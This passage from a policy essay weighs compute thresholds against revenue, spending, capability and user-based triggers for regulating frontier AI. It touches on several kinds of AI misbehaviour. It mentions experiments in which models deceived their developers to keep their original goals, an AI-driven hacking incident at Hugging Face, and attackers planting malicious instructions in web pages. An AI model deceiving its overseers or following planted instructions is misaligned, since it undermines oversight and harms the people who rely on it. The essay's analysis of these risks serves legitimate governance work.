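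California's recommendations go well beyond SB 53 in scope. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors, and it could order an emergency shutdown, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a "kill switch".

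Baseline standards would apply to every company, regardless of how much compute it used to train its models. But a start-up that adapts a small open model can hardly undergo the same inspections as OpenAI, so lawmakers would still need a way to decide how much testing each model requires.

### Better methods and data

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B have similar abilities but differ widely in training compute. DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024 lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. Meta used nearly 12 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months earlier.

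In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad exam (88.5% and 88.6%). DeepSeek-V3 did better on a set of graduate-level science questions (59% against 51%) and much better on a set of mathematics problems (90% against 74%).

DeepSeek-V3 benefited from several improvements. It is a sparse model, while Llama is dense. DeepSeek also fine-tuned it on reasoning examples from a stronger in-house model, which probably explains much of its lead in mathematics. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better pre-training. It does show that, within months, a newer model can make up for a 12-fold disadvantage in training compute, which is more than the gap between the EU and California thresholds.

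Training efficiency may vary between companies as well as over time. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't compare the figures directly. If he is right, two companies could use the same amount of training compute and produce models with quite different abilities, and a threshold that suits one company's models would be too high or too low for the other's.

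### Reinforcement learning

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pre-training loss to pace their work. Each developer would commit not to go below a given loss until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

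Faisal reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
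| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss (accurate text prediction) indicates a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

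Training compute is a broader measure than loss, because the EU and California both count reinforcement learning. The figures would be less of a problem for compute thresholds if o3's extra training had used a very large amount of compute. OpenAI has not published how much it used, but DeepSeek has published the amount for a similar case. In an experiment called R1-Zero, described in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The experiment took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used to train DeepSeek-V3.

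Such a small addition of compute would rarely push a model over a threshold, even though it took the model from weak to strong at competition mathematics. The result probably depended on how much the base model already knew. Software can also check answers in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that every ability would improve as much.

Adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together creates another difficulty, because a model learns less per operation from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model's prediction is compared with the real text at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before its final answer is graded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement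 learning. Two models with the same compute total could therefore differ a great deal if one developer had used half of it for reinforcement learning.

This inefficiency may partly restore the link between compute and capability. Once developers have made the early gains that take little compute, further progress through reinforcement learning needs much more, and this counts towards total training compute.

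### Inference compute

A developer can improve a finished model's results without using more training compute by letting the model work longer on each problem. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested the same preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of inference compute. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher level, which used 172 times as much compute.

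Most users would not find a gain of 12 percentage points worth the high cost of the extra inference, but a government or criminal group with one valuable target might. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on who runs it and how much they can spend, which a regulator can't tell from the amount of compute used to train it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that frontier AI laws largely assumed that better models would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. He suggests that a task that requires a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to solve in one attempt might require one trained with only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. This hundredfold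 saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and the o3 test suggests that using more inference compute in place of training compute can be expensive.

Ansari also points to scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. Much of the danger in the Hugging Face incident came from speed and persistence, which depend on inference compute and on the tools available to the model. Hugging Face wrote that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but the incident involved 17,600 actions in five days. That is about one every 25 seconds, day and night, which would be hard for a person to keep up.

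### Distillation

DeepSeek's R1 paper also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. After direct reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on the mathematics competition. When it was instead fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples produced with R1, it scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

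Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. The fine-tuning added very little. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the fine-tuning would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much as the original training.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would not make that total a better guide to the student's abilities. A single teacher can have thousands of students, most of them weak, and the added compute would put all of them above the threshold.

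Distillation needs a strong teacher model, so a compute threshold can still draw attention to a new ability when it first appears in a very large model. The threshold is much less useful for tracking that ability as it spreads to smaller student models, which are also easier to run. Ansari describes how compression makes abilities that once required a data centre available on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see how people use them.

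The evidence that distillation works with little compute comes mostly from mathematics, programming and other subjects that are easy to test. A student model may match its teacher in these subjects but still lack the broad knowledge or reliability that a long cyberattack would need. DeepSeek's results show only that small models can acquire an important part of a frontier model's ability.

### Specialised models

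Models for biology and chemistry can be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute that a general language model needs. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours on an in-house server, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and synthesis is a serious obstacle for an attacker. But the model used far too little compute to reach any threshold in current law.

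Newer biological models are much larger. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so by the standard formula its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 22 times the separate threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

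Definitions as well as compute thresholds keep these models outside the law. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, and the EU's guidelines focus on models that produce text, speech, images or video. A DNA model trained with 10^27 FLOP would probably be outside both, and no compute threshold could cover it unless the definitions changed.

A lower threshold, like the one in the revoked order, covers more biological models but still does little to identify the dangerous ones. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Including those genomes would hardly have changed the training compute but could have increased the risk considerably.

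### Hooker's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic. The same amount of compute produces different abilities as methods change, and a model trained with more compute can be less risky than one trained with less. Hooker also objects that a measure of training compute leaves out how people use the model after release.

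Later cases support most of Hooker's argument. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable, and o3 and GPT-4.5 show that the model with better pre-training isn't always the more capable one. Her conclusion is harder to establish than her observations, because a measure that is unreliable for individual models can still be useful for choosing which ones to test.

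Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a threshold is an initial filter. Heim and Koessler describe it this way, and Ansari describes other defenders who want capability evaluations and monitoring after release alongside it. Ansari himself accepts thresholds as a preliminary screen but not as a complete system. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise governments to decide first what a policy is for, and to be ready to change both what the threshold measures and the value it is set at.

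Few of Hooker's critics or supporters think that FLOP should decide which safeguards a model needs. They disagree about whether it is accurate enough for the more limited job of filtering models.

### Testing the first filter

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and the law firm Farella Braun + Martel mentions both errors in its account of the California report. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the regulator can relax. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct because the model may never reach the testing stage.

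DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold, yet their abilities were similar. The EU's presumption is therefore wrong about at least one of them: either DeepSeek-V3 deserved scrutiny or Llama didn't. Any fixed threshold separates some similar models that lie just on either side of it, but these two are far apart in training compute.

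Bommasani and colleagues chose their examples of frontier models in March 2025 for capability rather than compute, so those models provide another, slightly larger test. The first four figures in the table come from applying the standard formula to what the developers published, and cover only pre-training. The figures for Claude and Grok come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
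|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo S | Tencent | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Google | Not public |
| o3 | OpenAI | Not public |

Half of the eight models were probably below the EU's threshold, and only Grok-3 was clearly above California's. The list overstates the problem somewhat, because it names one model from each company rather than the eight best in the world. It is also based on the models' reputation for capability, and nobody has shown that QwQ-32B or Llama 3.3 was dangerous. Still, a threshold meant to identify frontier models would ideally cover more than half of them.

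Harmless models are easier to find above the 10^25 FLOP threshold than above 10^26 FLOP, because few models of any kind reach the higher one. Inflection's second model, for example, barely reached 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and would be far behind the frontier in 2026. The EU allows a provider to contest the presumption in such a case, and so few models exceed its threshold that the Commission can still consider them individually.

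If a model that should be regulated falls below the compute threshold, the EU can correct the miss more easily than California can, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold and SB 53 gives California no such power.

Nobody can calculate the true error rates of a compute threshold, because there is no complete list of dangerous models to compare with the FLOP figures. The available cases suggest that high training compute is still good evidence that a model is highly capable for its time, but that low training compute has become poor evidence of low capability. This is a problem for using compute as a first filter, because models below the threshold are let through on the assumption that they are less capable.

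### The compute behind a small final run

A developer whose final training run is modest may have used far more compute on the research that led to it. In 2024, final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. If the same share applied to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the number of operations was proportional to spending, the total including research would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

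Neither the EU nor California would count most of that research. This is reasonable because one experiment can contribute to many models, and a developer would have to divide its compute among them arbitrarily. But as a result, a company can spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute and still release models below every American threshold.

McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research, but he expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Much of the compute would then go to AI systems that design and run experiments, which is inference rather than training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things for the public: how compute is allocated, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

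The belief that only a few companies can afford frontier AI may therefore be truer of discovering new methods than of training any particular model, because later companies can skip much of the research.

This is a particular problem for international agreements. BackslashN describes Plan A, a proposal in which governments would let developers publish new algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If new algorithms allow a smaller, unmonitored cluster to train a dangerous model, publishing them is no longer safe. Another reply to the post concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov thinks it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and McCandlish's disclosure gives no figure for those abilities.

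## What else could trigger regulation, alone or together with training compute?

Regulation could be triggered by what a model can do instead of by the number of operations used to train it. It could also be triggered by the developer's revenue, research spending, number of users, or the share of its computing capacity that it devotes to research. An ideal trigger would be known before training starts, cheap to measure, easy for outsiders to check, hard for developers to game, and closely tied to the actual risk, but no candidate does well on all five criteria.

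| Trigger | Known before training | Cheap to measure | Outsiders can check it | Hard to game | Close to actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, for one planned run | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly, and less than before |
| Measured capability | No | No | Only with access to the model | No | Yes |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly | No |
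| Research spending | Yes, from budgets | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Number of users | No | Yes, except for downloadable models | Partly | Partly | Only for harm that grows with use |
| Share of compute spent on research | Yes, from plans | No | Only with auditors inside the company | No | Partly, through the speed of progress |

### Measured capability

A model's capability is the trigger most closely tied to the risk, but it is the hardest to apply in time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers also disagree about which properties matter. In some experiments, models have deceived their developers to avoid losing their original goals, but it is unclear whether they would do so in ordinary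 use.

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. If a worrying test result brings new legal duties, a company can avoid those duties by testing less. This matters because the public relies on these companies for much of what it knows about frontier models.

That problem is smaller if the government runs the tests. A US Senate bill, Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, would give federal agencies mandatory access to frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill defines those models by capability and can also cover a system that combines several of them. After testing, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance with the developer. The developer could still release the model without approval and would not have to fix what the tests found. But the government would still need a first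 filter, such as compute, to choose which models to test.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a capability-based definition and keep it up to date. An agency can revise its definition faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. But a developer planning next year's model would find it harder to predict whether the definition will cover it.

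### Revenue, spending and users

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. SB 53 uses it to separate large developers from the rest. But low revenue doesn't make a developer's models safer, and a well-funded laboratory can spend years on research before it has a product. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about federal legislation, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion.

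A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company. Research spending also pays for the experiments and training runs that produce new capabilities, so it is more closely tied to the risk than revenue is. At November 2026 rental prices, a company that spent $1 billion a year on research and put a tenth of it into one final training run could afford about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A $1 billion spending threshold is therefore currently equivalent to a compute threshold between the EU's and California's.

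The FLOP equivalent of a fixed spending limit will rise, however. At the average rate since 2023, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computation each year. If training methods also become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, the effective compute available to a company just below the spending limit grows by a factor of about 4.5 to 15 a year, compared with 3 to 10 for a company just below a fixed FLOP limit. A spending test is good at finding the biggest developers, but as a test of how capable their models are, it therefore becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold.

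The number of users matters for a different kind of harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on. An attacker could make it malfunction across the economy by planting malicious instructions in web pages, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. But nobody knows the number of users before release, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know it. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, so a trigger based on the number of users would have missed one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident, which was unreleased.

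A law can also regulate particular uses of AI rather than developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. An employer might have had to write one just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such rules also leave responsibility with users, who can seldom detect or correct a fault that arose during training.

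### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main target of frontier AI regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at general-purpose models trained on large, varied data sets. They stress that the amount is only an example, and that lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

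Ball and Ramakrishnan compare regulating AI developers with American banking law. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A medicine changes little once it is on the market, so it is practical to regulate each medicine separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and the software around them.

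Supervising the whole company would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a new training method and use it to build its own model. An employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might combine dozens of small models, each trained with little compute, into a system as dangerous as one large model. It might also pair a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot about them.

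This approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune, combine or extend existing models, so a law that requires a report on every new model has to say how large a change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on the new capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and file extra reports for major decisions.

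Suppose a model above the compute threshold helps to discover a much better training method, and the developer uses that method to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should count as covered, and what should happen if people did half the work of discovering the method. States could answer differently, so a developer might have duties for the same model in one state but not in another.

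A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already deal with such tactics in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so an attempt by one of them to split itself up would be easy to notice.

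A more serious weakness of their approach is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies far below the spending limit will have them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They argue that supervising the leading companies would still be necessary, since those companies would face new dangers first, and that governments should also prepare society to withstand misuse.

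They also expect lawmakers to update a company test less often than a model test, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. This is convincing if the aim is to supervise the leaders, whose research budgets are far above $1 billion, but less so if the aim is to find every dangerous model, because a company with a fixed budget can train a more capable model each year.

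### Combined tests in federal proposals

Most recent American proposals combine tests. A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only developers that meet both, so it covers fewer companies than a law that joins them with "or".

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, uses the same threshold as state law, 10^26 operations. Unlike California's law, it applies a revenue test even to ordinary "frontier developers", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. So the bill could apparently exempt a laboratory with no revenue, however much compute it used. Penalties would reach $1 million a day.

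The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would close this gap at its stricter levels. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its test for AI development spending counts every dollar regardless of how the company accounts for it, which also removes one way to game a spending limit. The bill would create a public register of large frontier developers and their owners, so outsiders could at least see which companies the law covers.

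In its *Advanced AI Framework*, also published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a lower compute threshold together with a test of the developer's size.

| Proposal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Great American AI Act, draft | 10^26 operations and a revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act | Several levels, with a development spending test at the stricter ones |
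| Secure AI Act | What a model or system can do |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Developers covered by Anthropic's framework would have to publish a safety framework and, every six months, a report on their overall risks. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator and protect their models against theft. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

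### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. The bill would also override state frontier AI laws such as SB 53.

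David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thought the bill reached too far. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. He said that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the rules would therefore impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that richer companies could absorb more easily. The article does not mention a size test.

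Anthropic's framework largely answers the objection about small firms, because its rules apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the size test. A start-up that spends $20 million on a run of 10^25 FLOP would have no duties if its AI revenue were $50 million and its research budget $200 million. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, likewise limits the rules to companies above at least one of the size test's two dollar thresholds.

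Sacks's objection to the October bill would be much stronger if the bill left out this size test. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. But he also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wants.

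Sacks's prediction that the rules will spread over time is also harder to dismiss. Any company with $500 million in revenue can already afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the price of computation has fallen over the long run, so the compute test will exempt fewer and fewer companies of that size that train their own models. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but not for the growth of the AI industry.

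The framework also does not define "AI-derived revenue", so it is unclear whether NVIDIA's chip sales count. If they do, NVIDIA is far above the revenue limit, although the model it trained with an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind the frontier.

Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because developing a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. Start-ups with that much money are not the small firms Sacks described. Still, a company just above the limit would have to pay for mostly the same reports, evaluations and security as a competitor with 50 times its revenue. Anthropic has already moved the revenue test in Sacks's direction since 2025, when Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency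 in Frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of around $100 million.

Sacks's claim that leading models take 100 times the proposed threshold is also doubtful. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, took 50 times the threshold. Some secret runs may have reached 100 times, or 10^27 FLOP, but according to McCandlish, a threshold near 10^27 would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The lower threshold proposed would cover more of Anthropic's own models, as well as more of its competitors'.

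### Limits on research compute

Final training runs use only a small part of a leading developer's compute, so some researchers would regulate all of that compute. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, which means controlling how soon more capable systems arrive. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the research group AI Futures Project, set out tentative proposals for American law in *How to pace the US frontier*.

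One proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including work to make models more capable. OpenAI's final training runs may have taken about 5% of its compute in 2025, so a company under this rule could still train a large model, but it would have almost no compute left for experiments to improve the next one.

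Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. Each company would have to publish all code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. Competitors could use anything valuable it published, so it would have little reason to hide capabilities research in that share, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government would also test the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the required shares if capabilities rose too fast.

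Lifland and colleagues list other options too. A temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. They think the best option in principle is a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside experts. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or hostile government could misuse them.

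Dean and Larsen, who also worked on the August proposals, describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) how a company could account for its compute. The company would log every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would include the code and data. Entries for inference would name the model and record whether its answers were later used in training. The log would normally include transcripts too, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them.

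AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. In one example, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 2% for customer requests whose answers feed into training. The rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. In an illustration of pacing, the capabilities share, which includes the requests that feed into training, falls from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%.

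The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of its errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, for example by using computing capacity elsewhere or misclassifying its research. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

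The hardest part is classifying work as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to write. For example, a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning could help one team prevent deception and another raise benchmark scores. Publishing the work, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, reduces the temptation to mislabel it, but published results can still help everyone build more capable models.

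A ban on AI systems that improve themselves has the same difficulty. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a programming agent that improves part of the training process would count, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and selects the best results.

Another weakness of limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research is that the research can still grow with the company. OpenAI's computing capacity has roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, a company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute would be using as much compute for it as before in about ten months. The regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total as well. It would also need another test, such as research spending, to decide which companies the limits apply to.

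### The argument over dropping compute

Joshua Achiam argues against using compute thresholds at all. Yo Shavit, who proposed the chip logs described earlier, would keep a compute test to protect smaller models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper contains much of the case for dropping compute as the main trigger. They cite the weaker link with capability and the disputes over what to count, and add that developers have a reason to keep each model just below the threshold. To prevent this, regulators would have to audit training practices in detail, which would be expensive for both sides and wouldn't make any model safer.

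Supporters of using training compute as a trigger can point to its practical advantages, especially early warning. According to Caputo, governments have been able to predict roughly how large an advance a new model would be from the size of the planned training run, and to prepare for it. Revenue and user numbers don't provide this warning. But it becomes less reliable as more of the improvement in models comes from post-training and inference.

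Another reason to keep a compute threshold is that it protects smaller models. If a law covers any model that might be dangerous, a student who fine-tunes a small one may need expensive tests to show that the law does not apply. With a compute threshold, a short calculation is enough. A test based on the developer's size would also exempt the student, but not a small spelling-correction model made by Google. A law that covers large developers can use a compute threshold to exempt their minor products.

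A threshold that only exempts minor models can be much lower than one meant to identify frontier models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt DeepSeek-V3, which matched a model trained with nearly 12 times as much compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would bring DeepSeek-V3 under the law and still exempt the student's model and most other small projects.

The 2025 California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues takes a position between these two. It accepts compute as an adjustable initial filter, so a size test or a capability test could then decide which duties follow.

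### The same model from two developers

Renting the computation to train the model from the earlier example, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $82 million at November 2026 prices. Suppose that a start-up with $30 million in annual revenue and $400 million in research spending makes this model, and that a leading company with $20 billion in revenue and an even larger research budget makes an identical one.

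| Trigger | Start-up's model | Leading company's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered |
| $1 billion in research spending | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's size test | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test | Not covered | Not covered |
| Measured capability | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |
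| Large number of users | Probably not at first | Probably, soon after release |
| Limits on research compute | Only if the rules include small developers | Covered through the company's total compute |

Only the compute and capability tests treat the two models alike. Treating them differently makes sense for risks that come from the company, such as the theft of its research or the failure of a service that millions of people use. It makes less sense if the model can help someone design a biological weapon, because the start-up's model is just as useful for that and may be easier to steal.

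A test based on revenue alone would not cover a research laboratory with no revenue and a budget of $1.5 billion, but Anthropic's combined test would, because the laboratory exceeds the spending limit. Anthropic's framework would also begin to cover the start-up if its model became popular enough to earn more than $500 million a year, even if the company never trained the model further.
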